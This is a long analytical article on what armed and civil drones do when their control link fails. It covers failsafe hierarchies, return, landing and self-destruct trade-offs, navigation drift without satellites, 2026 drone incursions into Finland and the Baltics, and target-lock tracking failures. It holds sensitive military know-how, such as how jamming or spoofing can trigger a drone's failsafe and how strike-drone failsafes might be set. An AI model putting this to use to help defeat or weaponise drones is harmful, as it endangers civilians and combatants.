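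If the drone has no usable position for the flight home, ArduPilot lands it where it is. PX4 tries to return, then to land, and if it has no position estimate, it descends. Jammers may block satellite navigation and the control link at the same time, so a drone set to return may come down near the jammer.

The battery limits how long a drone can wait for the link to return. PX4 can start the flight home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get there. An FPV drone near the end of a one-way trip may already have too little battery to get home when it loses the link.

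If several faults occur together, PX4 carries out the most severe response that any of them calls for. From mildest to most severe, the responses are no action, a warning, holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which shuts down the controllers and may release a parachute. For example, if losing the pilot's stick input calls for a return and losing the ground station calls for a landing, the drone lands. This order suits a camera drone, but on a strike drone "no action" may mean that a programmed attack continues, which makes it the most dangerous response. Designers of strike drones therefore need a different ranking, and have to decide, for instance, whether a fault should make the drone land with a live warhead or finish the attack.

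One way to keep such rules consistent is to write them in formal logic. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this for drones under cyberattack in *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System*. A typical rule forbids a certain condition between take-off and landing and names a countermeasure, such as hovering or returning, if it occurs. Software then builds a controller that obeys all the rules. They tested their controller in ArduPilot's simulator. A lock could be one more condition in such a rule, but people would still have to choose the rules, because the method only ensures that the drone follows them.

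The right response also changes during the flight. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides a drone's operation into phases, from planning to the checks after landing, and adds an emergency state that the drone can enter from any phase. The survey treats the mission as a single phase, which is too coarse for an attack. The first three rows of the following table follow the civil autopilots, and the others extend their logic to a strike drone.

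| Phase when the link fails | Condition the autopilot can check | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Motors disarmed, or armed but landed | Do nothing, or switch the motors off |
| Flight out, position known | Enough battery to get home | Wait for the link, then return |
| Flight out, position unknown | No usable satellite signal | Land or descend |
| Search for a target | No lock | Wait or return; with suitable software, fly to a preset point or search an area |
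| Target selected but not locked | No lock | The same as during the search |
| Target locked | Software is following an object | Break off, or hold course to the target |
| Last moments of the dive | Timer still running | None; the drone continues on its last command or its lock |

An FPV pilot may decide to attack a truck before marking it as the target. Until the pilot marks it, the drone has no record of that decision, so the autopilot has to treat the drone as if it were still searching.

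### Who sets the response, and who knows it

The autopilot's developers choose the default response. The drone's manufacturer can change it before delivery, and a unit's technicians or the operator can often change it again. Betaflight users, for example, can choose whether the drone drops, lands or flies home.

*RC Loss Failsafe Trigger (Advanced Mode)*, a page in DeltaQuad's manual for its Evo GOV drone, lists a factory setting that returns the drone home after five seconds without the pilot's radio signal. The page tells users to ignore this setting because the Evo GOV has no physical radio link of that kind. Users have to choose the response to a lost connection under a different heading. An operator who changed only the first setting could wrongly believe that the drone's behaviour had changed.

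Lost-link procedures also differ between models. In 2012, George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, noted that manufacturers and operators all used different procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers. The aircraft are also less predictable for a crew that switches from one model to another.

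Operators who have the settings and the time can work out much of a drone's response before launch. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, a public web page, runs the same code as the drone. A user enters the settings, the type of aircraft and the faults, and sees which response follows. Without such a tool, the response can be hard to predict. In *Data Link failsafe in Mission Mode*, a post on PX4's forum, a user who had found very little documentation on the subject asks whether a plane with its failsafes disabled would continue its mission after losing the link.

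After the control link fails, the drone can report only over a connection that still works. ArduPilot planes send the ground station a message when a failsafe starts, and Betaflight shows a warning in the pilot's video feed. If the video link has also failed, the operator sees neither the warning nor the drone's behaviour, and can only infer the response from the stored settings. This inference is unreliable because the response may depend on whether the drone still has a position estimate, which the operator can no longer check.

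### When the link returns

The simplest rule is to hand control back as soon as the signal returns. Betaflight does this during the first 1.5 s, and ArduPilot's planes go back to their earlier mode after a short loss. After a longer loss, the planes stay in failsafe mode, even with a good link, until the pilot selects another mode. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* gives the same rule for multi-rotor drones. This wait protects a pilot who isn't ready to take over.

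If the drone is flying home, Betaflight also requires the signal to stay good for half a second, and the pilot must then move the sticks well away from the centre to regain control. If the drone has already stopped its motors, restoring the link will not save it.

In *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a pilot who had come to trust ArduPilot's rule describes losing a new plane because of an exception to it. He switched off his transmitter in flight to demonstrate that the plane would come home. When he switched it on again, he had to move all its switches to a set position, which put the mode switch on manual. The plane left its return mode as soon as it received the signal, and crashed before he realized he was flying it. A developer replied that this was intended, because the "last command wins".

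Another user proposed that the autopilot ignore any switch the pilot had moved during the outage. This would have saved the plane, but on a strike drone it could kill someone. Suppose the operator sees a person walk up to the truck and sets the switch to abort while the link is down. Under the developer's rule, the drone follows the last command and breaks off as soon as the link returns. Under the proposed rule, it continues until the operator moves the switch again. The developer's rule is safer for an abort, but a switch left on "attack" would also take effect.

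A signal that reaches the drone after an outage might not come from the operator. Mekdad and colleagues broke the link to a Crazyflie drone in manual mode. The drone stayed in the air waiting for commands, and they took control of it with a second radio. A strike drone that accepts orders after an outage therefore has to verify who is sending them.

A restored link doesn't by itself stop an attack. Under ArduPilot's rule for long losses, a drone whose stored response is to hold course to a locked target would keep attacking until the operator intervened. If the autopilot needs 0.5 s to accept the signal, the operator 2 s to take in the picture and react, and the drone 1.5 s to pull out of its dive, an abort takes 4 s, or 112 m at the assumed speed. A link that returns less than 4 s before impact is therefore too late for an abort. If the link to the drone in the example returned after 10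 s, with 16 s left, an operator with a working video link could watch the truck for up to 12 s more and still call off the attack.

A drone that keeps flying towards a jammer beside its target is unlikely to regain its link, because the jamming gets stronger as it approaches. The link would return only if the jammer stopped transmitting or briefly missed the channel, or if the crew brought up a relay. A drone that turns back flies out of the jamming and may regain its link at about the distance where it lost it. The operator is therefore most likely to regain the ability to abort when the drone has already broken off the attack.

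## Hovering, returning, landing or self-destructing

A strike drone that loses its control link can suspend the attack and wait, or abandon it by flying home, landing or destroying itself. Each response needs something the drone may no longer have, such as enough battery or a known position. Unless self-destruction works, someone also has to deal with a live warhead afterwards.

### Waiting for the link

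Hovering leaves the decision about the target with the operator. If the link in the truck example fails 740 m and 26 s before impact (both assumed) and comes back a minute later, the operator can look at the truck again and decide whether to attack. A winged drone can't stop in the air, so it circles. At the assumed 28 m/s, it passes the same point on a circle of 100 m radius every 22 s. A gunner on the ground can predict its path after watching one lap, and a hovering drone is even easier to hit.

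Waiting also uses the battery the drone needs to get home. When the link fails, the drone is 9.26 km from the operator and has been flying for about 5.5 minutes. Suppose it can hover, hovering drains the battery as fast as flying, and the battery lasts 12 minutes. The drone can then wait 58 s before it has to turn back. With a 5 m/s headwind on the way home, it wouldn't get there even if it turned back at once.

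Where the drone waits affects its chance of regaining the link. If it hovers where the link failed, it will probably regain it only if the jammer stops. If it first backs off to 1 km from the truck, the jamming-to-signal ratio falls by half, which may be enough to restore the link.

To stay over one spot, the drone has to measure its movement, which civil drones usually do by satellite navigation. Without that signal, a drone that only keeps itself level drifts with the wind, by 300 m a minute in a wind of 5 m/s. A camera pointed at the ground can detect the drift for the autopilot to correct, provided there is enough light and visible detail on the ground.

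### Flying home

Returning saves the aircraft and takes the warhead away from people near the target, but it also brings the warhead back to the crew. If the fuze, the device that sets off the charge, has armed in flight and can't go back to a safe state, the crew has to take cover when the drone returns.

Some makers of loitering munitions advertise that their weapons can return. The Israeli company Rafael says that an operator can call off an attack by its Spike Firefly, a small munition with rotors, and bring it back for another flight. Israel Aerospace Industries makes a similar claim for its four-rotor Rotem. Both manufacturers' claims concern a return that an operator orders over a working link, and don't cover what the munition does when the link is lost.

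The drone also needs the right home position stored. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, cite a poll of 774 owners of a popular camera drone. Nearly a third had seen their drone fly away, and 122 never got it back. The researchers searched online discussions and concluded that the return setting was the most common cause. Impatient users had taken off before the drone saved its new home position, so it headed for an earlier take-off spot, which could be several states away. Online complaints are weak evidence of how common the fault is, but a strike crew that moves often and launches in a hurry could easily make the same mistake. Their armed drone would then fly to a position the crew had left, where there might now be other people.

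Even when the home position is correct, an enemy reconnaissance drone can follow the returning aircraft to its crew. The crew can choose a return point some distance away, but then somebody has to walk out and fetch the drone. Friendly troops along the route may also shoot at it, since they can't easily tell a returning drone from an incoming enemy one from the ground.

### Finding the way without satellites

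A return is hardest when the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the control link. The drone can still estimate its position with accelerometers, sensors that measure changes in its motion. The autopilot adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Any constant error in the sensor, called a bias, goes through both sums, so the position error grows with the square of the time:

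position error = ½ × bias × time²

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.01 g (about 0.098 m/s²) makes the estimated position wrong by about 180 m after one minute and 4.4 km after five. An error of about 0.6 degrees in the drone's estimated tilt has the same effect, because the autopilot mistakes a small part of gravity for horizontal acceleration.

Many winged drones avoid this double sum by relying on airspeed and compass heading. Their error comes mostly from wind the autopilot doesn't know about and grows in proportion to time.

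| Time without a satellite position | Error with a bias of 0.01 g | Error with a bias of 0.001 g | Drift in an unmeasured 5 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 m | 0.5 m | 50 m |
| 1 min | 180 m | 18 m | 300 m |
| 5 min | 4.4 km | 440 m | 1.5 km |
| 5.5 min (the flight home in the example) | 5.4 km | 540 m | 1.7 km |

With the larger bias, the drone in the example would miss its home position by more than half the length of the trip. But it may only need to fly out of the jamming, which would give the operator a chance to reconnect. Flying back 1 km takes 36 s at the assumed speed. If satellite navigation failed at the same moment as the control link, the error after 36 s is only about 60 m, which is small enough for the drone to get out of the jamming. If satellite navigation failed earlier, the error is larger because it has been growing since then.

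Cameras reduce the error in two ways. Software can follow features on the ground from one picture to the next and use the drone's height to calculate how far it has moved. The error in this estimate grows with the distance flown, much more slowly than an error that grows with the square of the time. If it is 2 percent of the distance (an assumption), the drone in the example gets to within about 190 m of home. Software can also match the picture to a stored map or earlier photographs. A good match gives the drone's actual position and removes the accumulated error. Both methods work poorly in darkness, fog and snow, and open water has no fixed features to follow. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, adds that an enemy could blind the camera with a laser or, over a small area, change the texture of the ground.

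The autopilot can detect a false satellite signal by comparing the satellite position with the motion its accelerometers measure, and rejecting a position that this motion can't explain. Behzadan considers this attractive in theory but says it requires very reliable sensors, which are too expensive for most small drones. If the accelerometers have a bias of 0.01 g, the autopilot can't distinguish a false signal that shifts the position by 180 m over a minute from sensor error.

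### Large aircraft and their stored routes

Large armed aircraft such as the Reaper are programmed with a lost-link route, which the crew updates during the flight. The aircraft typically climbs, flies to a safe area, circles there while the crew tries to reconnect, and heads for an airfield if they can't. The routine depends on the aircraft's other systems still working.

In April 2006, a Predator B, an unarmed border-patrol version of the Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its engine stopped and it couldn't carry out its lost-link routine. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console froze and he moved to a second one, where a lever was set to cut off fuel, which stopped the engine. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why, so he deliberately switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link routine. The aircraft was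 then supposed to climb to 15,000 feet, which it couldn't do without an engine. It sank below the radio horizon and crashed. Nobody was injured.

Other drones kept flying out of control. Afman and colleagues mention a 3,000-pound US Navy helicopter drone that flew on by itself for 30 minutes in 2010 after a software fault cut its connection. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik combat drones, a jet of more than 20 tonnes, after it had crossed into Ukrainian-held territory. The BBC reported that experts suspected a loss of control and that the wreckage included remains of a glide bomb. Russia gave no explanation, so it isn't publicly known whether the link failed, or whether the drone had a route home and didn't follow it. A missile from a crewed aircraft was the last resort, as it was for the errant Reaper over Afghanistan in 2009.

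The best public source on how often such failures occur is still Craig Whitlock's *When Drones Fall From the Sky*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation. It counted more than 400 crashes of large US military drones since 2001 and found interrupted or lost links in over a quarter of the worst ones. Some of those crashes had several causes, so the figure is not the share caused by a lost link alone. It also leaves out flights on which the routine worked, since those ended without an accident report.

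### Landing, and the drone that Iran obtained

Landing needs the least navigation, because the drone only has to come down. But a small drone's autopilot usually can't tell whether it is descending onto a field, a road or a roof. A parachute softens the landing only if the drone is high enough for it to open. Afman and colleagues note that the higher the parachute opens, the harder it is to predict where the wind will carry the drone.

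Whoever reaches a landed drone first gets the warhead, the radio and any software and recordings on board. Near the front, that may well be the enemy. In the truck example, a drone set to land when it loses the link would come down 740 m (assumed) from the enemy truck.

The best-known captured drone is an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth reconnaissance aircraft that Iranian television showed almost intact in December 2011. NATO had said a few days earlier that operators had lost control of an unarmed aircraft over western Afghanistan, and President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the drone back. How the aircraft came down in Iran is disputed.

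An Iranian engineer told Scott Peterson and Payam Faramarzi of the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists first jammed the control link, which made the aircraft fall back on its autopilot. He said they then transmitted false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran at what its computer calculated to be its base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to a slight difference in altitude between the landing site and the base. American officials blamed a malfunction and said they had no sign of an Iranian attack.

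Neither side has published conclusive evidence. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, showed that part of the Iranian account is physically possible. In a 2012 test, they made a small hovering helicopter descend by sending it false GPS signals. But the helicopter used civil GPS, while a military aircraft can normally use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. The intact airframe fits a controlled landing, but it might also fit a shallow glide after a fault. If the engineer's account is true, the aircraft landed in Iran by following its own return routine.

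### A failsafe that the enemy knows

An enemy who knows a drone's failsafe can trigger it on purpose. Behzadan describes a typical scheme in which a drone hovers after a temporary fault, returns after a lasting one and destroys itself if it is captured or crashes. Jamming at first counts as a temporary fault, so an enemy can jam the link to make the drone hover, then shoot it down or catch it. Behzadan considers self-destruction more dangerous to manipulate, because an enemy could feed the sensors false readings that indicate a capture and make a working drone blow itself up. His paper analyses these weaknesses but does not test them on an aircraft.

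Afman and colleagues point out that a thief who cuts a delivery drone's connection may only have to wait for it to land and then take the parcel. If the drone is programmed to return when it loses the connection, the thief also has to jam GPS, and the drone then tends to crash or make an unmanaged landing.

Other researchers count on the failsafe as part of a defence. In *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target with Multiple Agents*, Papaioannou, Kolios and Ellinas (2023) propose a team of drones that chase an intruder and jam its satellite navigation without interfering too much with one another. They simulated the chase in three dimensions, with obstacles and noisy radar. They assume that uninterrupted jamming makes the intruder carry out its failsafe and "thus terminate its mission".

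They say they assume this because most consumer drones return or land by themselves when they lose a signal, and because they confirmed automatic landing in an earlier experiment. They restrict the claim to drones that aren't built to military standards. The assumption is sound for a camera drone over an airport but could be badly wrong for a strike drone, which may carry on with the attack if it navigates by camera or follows a locked object.

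This also explains why armies are reluctant to program their drones to abandon an attack when the link is lost. If every drone that lost its link went home, the 10 W jammer assumed in the truck example would protect the truck from all of them, as long as no operator could lock onto the truck from further away. A crew could vary the failsafe from drone to drone so that the enemy couldn't rely on it, but then neither could its own troops or civilians who find a drone hovering above their street.

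### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A drone self-destructs by setting off its warhead or a smaller charge. This keeps the technology from the enemy and, if it works, leaves no live warhead behind. The trigger may be a command from the operator, a timer that starts at link loss, a nearly empty battery or a crash. Only the command needs a working link. The Turkish company STM advertises an emergency self-destruct option for its Kargu loitering munition, but its advertising doesn't cover what happens if the link has already failed.

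Self-deactivation disables the warhead without detonating it. In the simplest form, the fuze needs power from a battery that runs down. The explosive remains, and a person who finds the drone can't tell from the outside whether the fuze still works.

A drone that self-destructs or shuts down still leaves a danger to people below. A timer or a low battery triggers the explosion, and the drone may be above a house at that moment. If the drone instead disables its warhead and stops its motors, it still falls. Without air resistance, a fall from 100 m would take about 4.5 s, and a drone that was flying level at the assumed 28 m/s would land some 126 m further on.

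Even a small drone can kill without its warhead. Afman and colleagues recorded the crash of a 2.5 kg quadcopter and estimated an impact force of about 250 newtons, which they judged enough to fracture a skull about half the time. They also cite a French limit of 69 joules on impact energy. A drone of that weight reaches the limit after falling less than 3 m. For civil drones, they propose blades that trim the spinning propellers, leaving just enough lift for a slow descent that someone might still be able to steer.

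How reliable does a self-destruct device have to be? States have agreed on figures for a comparable weapon, the mine that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. The standards are in Amended Protocol II (1996) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. For remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, its technical annex requires two mechanisms:

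- Self-destruction must be designed so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- A backup self-deactivation feature must, together with self-destruction, leave no more than one in 1,000 activated mines working as a mine after 120 days.

For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages. These rules don't set a standard for strike drones, but the same calculation can be applied to them. If a drone's self-destruct device works 95 percent of the time, 1,000 activations leave 50 live warheads. That failure rate is below the 10 percent allowed for an anti-personnel mine's first mechanism, but 50 times the one in 1,000 allowed for both mechanisms together. To reach the combined figure, a backup would have to disable 49 of the 50 remaining warheads.

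A backup that works 98 percent of the time in bench tests may work less often in the field, because the crash that breaks the main device can also break the backup. The mine standard also allows a scattered mine up to 30 days to destroy itself, while a drone that falls in a village may attract people within minutes.

### Drones that came down in third countries

During 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones on their way to Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea repeatedly came down in Finland and the Baltic states. In the cases where investigators have named a cause, satellite navigation failed. No investigator has established the loss of a control link, and the basic versions of these drones don't have one. News reports still often describe them as drones that lost control.

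Finland has the most complete findings. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that three drones were found in late March near Kouvola, in Luumäki and on the ice of a lake in Parikkala, and a fourth in Iitti in April. In September the police and the border guard concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său* reports that the agencies relied on technical examinations, tracking data and information from other countries, including Ukraine. Antena 3 blames Russian jammers, but in the joint statement it quotes, the agencies don't say who did the jamming.

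The mention of weather makes sense because a drone that has lost its satellite position and steers by heading and airspeed drifts with the wind. Assuming a steady crosswind of 10 m/s, it would drift 36 km in an hour, enough to carry it a long way inland from a coastal route.

All four drones carried explosives. One exploded in the air, and the authorities found the other three and destroyed them in controlled explosions, according to LB.ua's *Фінляндія закрила справу щодо чотирьох українських дронів* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The three intact warheads show that a drone can still be dangerous after it loses its way. They can't be counted as self-destruct failures, because the public record doesn't show whether these drones had a self-destruct device.

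The first official statements were sometimes wrong. DW reported that police had identified the Kouvola drone as an AN-196, a large type with a range of at least 1,000 km. Defence24 later reported that investigators had corrected this, saying the drones were much smaller and could fly about 700 km.

The evidence from Estonia is thinner. On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) quotes the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service as confirming that the drone was Ukrainian. But prosecutors later closed the case, saying that too little of the drone was left after the explosion to determine its origin reliably, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone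 incident*. They also couldn't establish how it reached the power station.

On 19 May a Romanian NATO fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the Estonian military reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing of GPS signals at the time. That makes it likely, but not certain, that the drone's navigation failed.

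The most serious political consequences came in Latvia, where two drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne on 7 May and the government fell soon afterwards. According to UNIAN's *Сибига раскрыл причину инцидента с украинскими дронами в Латвии*, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wrote that an investigation had proved Russia deliberately diverted the drones, but he didn't publish the evidence. ČT24's *V lotyšských ozbrojených silách za incident s dronem nebude nikdo potrestán* (2026), published more than two months after the crash, still describes both the drones' Ukrainian origin and the Russian diversion as presumed. Latvia completed a review, but it concerned the armed forces' response, and the report is secret.

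The main dispute is whether Russia steers drones into NATO countries on purpose. Ukraine says it has intelligence that Russia does. In NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia*, a senior Swedish military source gave another explanation, that Ukraine flies its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia won't risk firing into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this, but even a small navigation error on such a route would take a drone across the border.

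Jamming alone can't send a drone to a chosen place. That would take false signals. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official alleged such signals were used. The Finnish finding of jamming and wind fits accidental drift better than deliberate steering, at least for those four drones.

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones on 12 days in 2026, and six drones that fell on Estonian territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) lists the possible causes he gave, including route-setting mistakes, Russian jamming and Russian gunfire. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached southern Estonia through Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine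 exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones, including this one, strayed into Baltic airspace that night. Herem also said that thousands of drones had attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia over the period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent entered Estonia.

About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). The Polish government called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course.

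A geofence, a stored rule that ends the flight at a border, wouldn't have helped much with the drones in Finland. It compares the drone's position with a line on a map, and jamming had left these drones unable to determine their position. A clock still works under jamming, so a fuze that disables itself once the planned flight time has passed could have made the warheads less dangerous to the people who found them, though only on drones that stayed in the air that long.

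## Holding course to a target the operator has locked

A jammer could protect a target from any drone that turned back or landed when it lost its link, so crews often prefer a drone that carries on. The drone can either keep the heading it had when the link failed, or track the object the operator locked and correct its course to follow it. News reports and advertisements describe both in much the same words.

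### What a held heading can hit

Suppose the link in the truck example fails 740 m and 26 s before impact (both assumed), and the drone keeps its heading. A 1-degree heading error makes it pass about 13 m to one side of the truck. If the truck drives off across the drone's path at 5 m/s, it will have moved 130 m by the time the drone arrives. A change in the wind also pushes the drone off course, because nobody corrects for it.

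| Error (all values assumed) | Link fails at 740 m, 26 s | Link fails at 245 m, 9 s | Link fails at 100 m, 3.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading off by 1 degree | 13 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Crosswind picks up by 2 m/s | 52 m | 18 m | 7 m |
| Target moves sideways at 5 m/s | 130 m | 45 m | 18 m |

A drone that only holds its heading has a fair chance of hitting a parked truck, perhaps 7 m long, if the link fails in the last 100 m, but it is unlikely to hit the truck if the link fails at 740 m. If it misses, the warhead still explodes and could hit something else, such as a farmhouse 13 m to the side of the truck.

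Ukrainian crews mostly use a held heading to get through jamming rather than to hit a target. The CSIS study of Ukrainian drone software describes a widely used targeting system, the VGI-9, that has separate modes for holding a heading and for holding course to a locked target. When the on-screen signal reading shows interference, the pilot levels the drone and switches on "cruise control", which fixes its height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target and locks it with the other mode.

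The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, also has both modes. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, its cruise mode can take over when jamming cuts off the pilot and keep the drone on its path until control returns. StableLink, a rival product from NORDA Dynamics, holds direction and height and also compensates for wind. The company sells it mainly for relay drones, which do not attack. On the Russian side, the Institute for the Study of War relays an arms-industry source's claim that one operator can switch between several FPV drones while the others fly on in cruise control.

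A drone that holds its height would fly straight over the truck. Its link would return about 860 m beyond the truck, 57 s after failing, according to the formula behind the 740 m figure. The pilot could then turn the drone round and try again, but the same jammer would break the link on the way back.

### From the operator's mark to the next frame

To lock a target, the pilot moves a box or cross over an object in the camera picture and flips a switch. The software then stores a description of what is under the mark. In the simplest trackers, that description is the patch of pixels itself. Others pass the patch through a neural network that gives similar numbers for pictures of the same object, even if the light or angle changes.

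The software searches for the locked target in each new frame. At 30 frames a second, a truck moving at 5 m/s travels only 17 cm between frames, so the search can stay close to where the truck last was. The software scores each patch of the image in that area by how closely it matches the stored description. If the best score is high enough, the software treats that patch as the target, and the autopilot steers towards it. In a demonstration that The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, one algorithm tracked a moving truck and a second flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

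The software keeps updating its stored description of the truck from recent frames, because the truck's appearance changes during the approach. Between 740 m and 100 m, the truck becomes more than seven times as wide in the picture, and the drone may see it from a steeper angle. Each update can take in a little of the background, and after enough updates the software may be following a patch of road.

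The score, often called confidence, measures how closely an object resembles the locked target, not the probability that the software has the right object. Two trucks of the same model can both score very high, and the right truck can score low because a cloud has covered the sun.

Even a very reliable tracker has many chances to go wrong. At 30 frames a second, it makes 780 comparisons in 26 s. If the chance of jumping to a wrong object were one in 10,000 per frame and every frame were independent (the rate and the independence are both assumptions), about one attack in 13 would include a jump. Real errors cluster when a similar object is close by or the picture is bad, so they aren't independent.

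If the object disappears behind a tree, no patch of the image matches it well, and a simple tracker loses it. A more capable one estimates the object's position from its last speed and direction, and waits for a match there. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), a civil research paper, combines the two steps. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from imperfect measurements, predicts the hidden object's position, and a neural network checks by appearance whether whatever emerges is the same object.

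### How a lock goes wrong

Many locks fail because the target is too small in the picture. If a camera spreads 640 pixels over a 90-degree view, a 7 m truck seen from the side is 3 pixels wide at 740 m, between 4 and 5 at 500 m, and 22 at 100 m. At 3 pixels wide, a truck looks much like a shed. A narrower lens gives more detail, but the target leaves the picture more easily when the drone turns or a gust tilts it.

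Smoke, fog and dusk remove the contrast that the comparison depends on, and shadows do so more briefly. A tracker that locks onto a set of pixels can lose a target that passes through shade or a line of trees. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one of the biggest changes in his software is that it recognises the target itself in those conditions. The same article describes a test in western Ukraine in which a cheap attack drone had to find a car from pictures taken by a reconnaissance drone. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it corrected itself. A drone 26 s from impact would not have time to recover from such an error.

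Similar objects cause a different kind of failure, because the software may report a good lock throughout. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), which covers drones that track other drones, reports that its method can fail with look-alike objects, motion blur, very small targets and targets that leave the frame. With look-alikes, the software sometimes settled on a position that was wrong but visually plausible. When a target had been out of frame for a long time, the software's record of it could be out of date. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) reports a better result from a small DJI Tello drone, which kept following a person in black and ignored another in red. The difference in colour made them easier to tell apart than army trucks of the same model and colour.

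If the pilot marks a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, good tracking software follows it accurately until the drone hits it. But an engineer at Fourth Law, which makes such software, told the American news site WhoWhatWhy that the company's system can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. CSIS also says such software can spot decoys, but adds that developers have to keep retraining it as the other side's methods change.

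The best-known apparent case in combat of a lock jumping off its target involved a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition with an automatic target lock. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The tracking software may have drifted onto the background, but a steering fault could also have caused the miss.

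A drone sometimes misses even when the lock is good. In *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison complains that a gust near the ground can carry a drone off course and that the algorithm can't start a second pass. A pilot with a working link could try to pull up and make one.

### When the software finds the object again

If the control link has failed and the software then loses its target, the drone needs another stored response. It can keep its heading, with the errors already described, break off if it has enough height, or search for the target and resume the attack when something matches. In the last case, the drone may no longer be attacking what the operator chose.

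Suppose an operator marks the second of three identical trucks driving at 5 m/s, 20 m apart. The control link fails, then all three pass behind a row of trees for 4 s. If the truck keeps its speed, it comes out 20 m further on. If it may have braked or accelerated by up to 2 m/s², it could be as much as 16 m ahead of or behind that point. This simple estimate ignores that a braking truck would stop before it reversed. The software therefore has to search 32 m of road, enough to hold two of the trucks.

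A tracker compares candidates in every frame, but the short interval between frames guarantees that it is still following the same truck. The marked truck moves only 17 cm in that time, and no other truck can take its place. After 4 s behind trees, the software has only appearance to go by, which can't separate identical trucks.

*CosFly-VLA* (2026), a paper on drones that follow moving objects, describes a similar change. While the target is visible, the drone follows it by sight. Once it is hidden, tracking becomes "a closed-loop decision problem", in which the software has to infer where the target went and act without seeing it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman says that military software compares the camera picture with examples loaded beforehand. That would make the problem harder, because examples of trucks in general can confirm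 that an object is a truck, but not that it is the truck the operator marked.

A drone can hit the wrong object without selecting a new target. The Lancet that hit a debris pile, for example, was trying to follow a vehicle and failed. A designer may instead give the drone a rule to attack the best match it finds after a gap in tracking. If only one object could be the marked one, the rule carries out the operator's choice. If several could be, the attack is a new target selection, even if the manual calls it recovery of the lock, because the operator chose only a kind of object and the software chose which one to attack.

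How close the software comes to finding its own target depends on two settings, the longest gap after which it may resume a lost lock and the lowest score it accepts for a match. If they are too strict, drones are wasted when a target passes behind a single tree. Loose settings come close to letting the software find its own target. The makers whose products appear in this section advertise how well their drones keep a lock, but not how long the software may keep looking after losing one.

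### Locks in combat

Russian forces apparently intercepted video from a Ukrainian FPV drone, and a Telegram channel published it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, which follows an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, describes the footage. Early in the clip, the screen shows several times that the drone has lost its control signal. At 56 seconds, a menu appears and the drone waits for the operator to confirm a target. At 1:02 it locks on, and the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

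This is good evidence that a person confirmed the target and the software then took over the steering, but weaker evidence for the headline claim that the drone continued after losing its signal. All the signal losses with times given in the article came before the lock, and the control link must have been working again for the operator to confirm the target. According to the article, the attack could have failed if the drone had lost its connection earlier, because the pilot has to fly it to a suitable starting point by hand.

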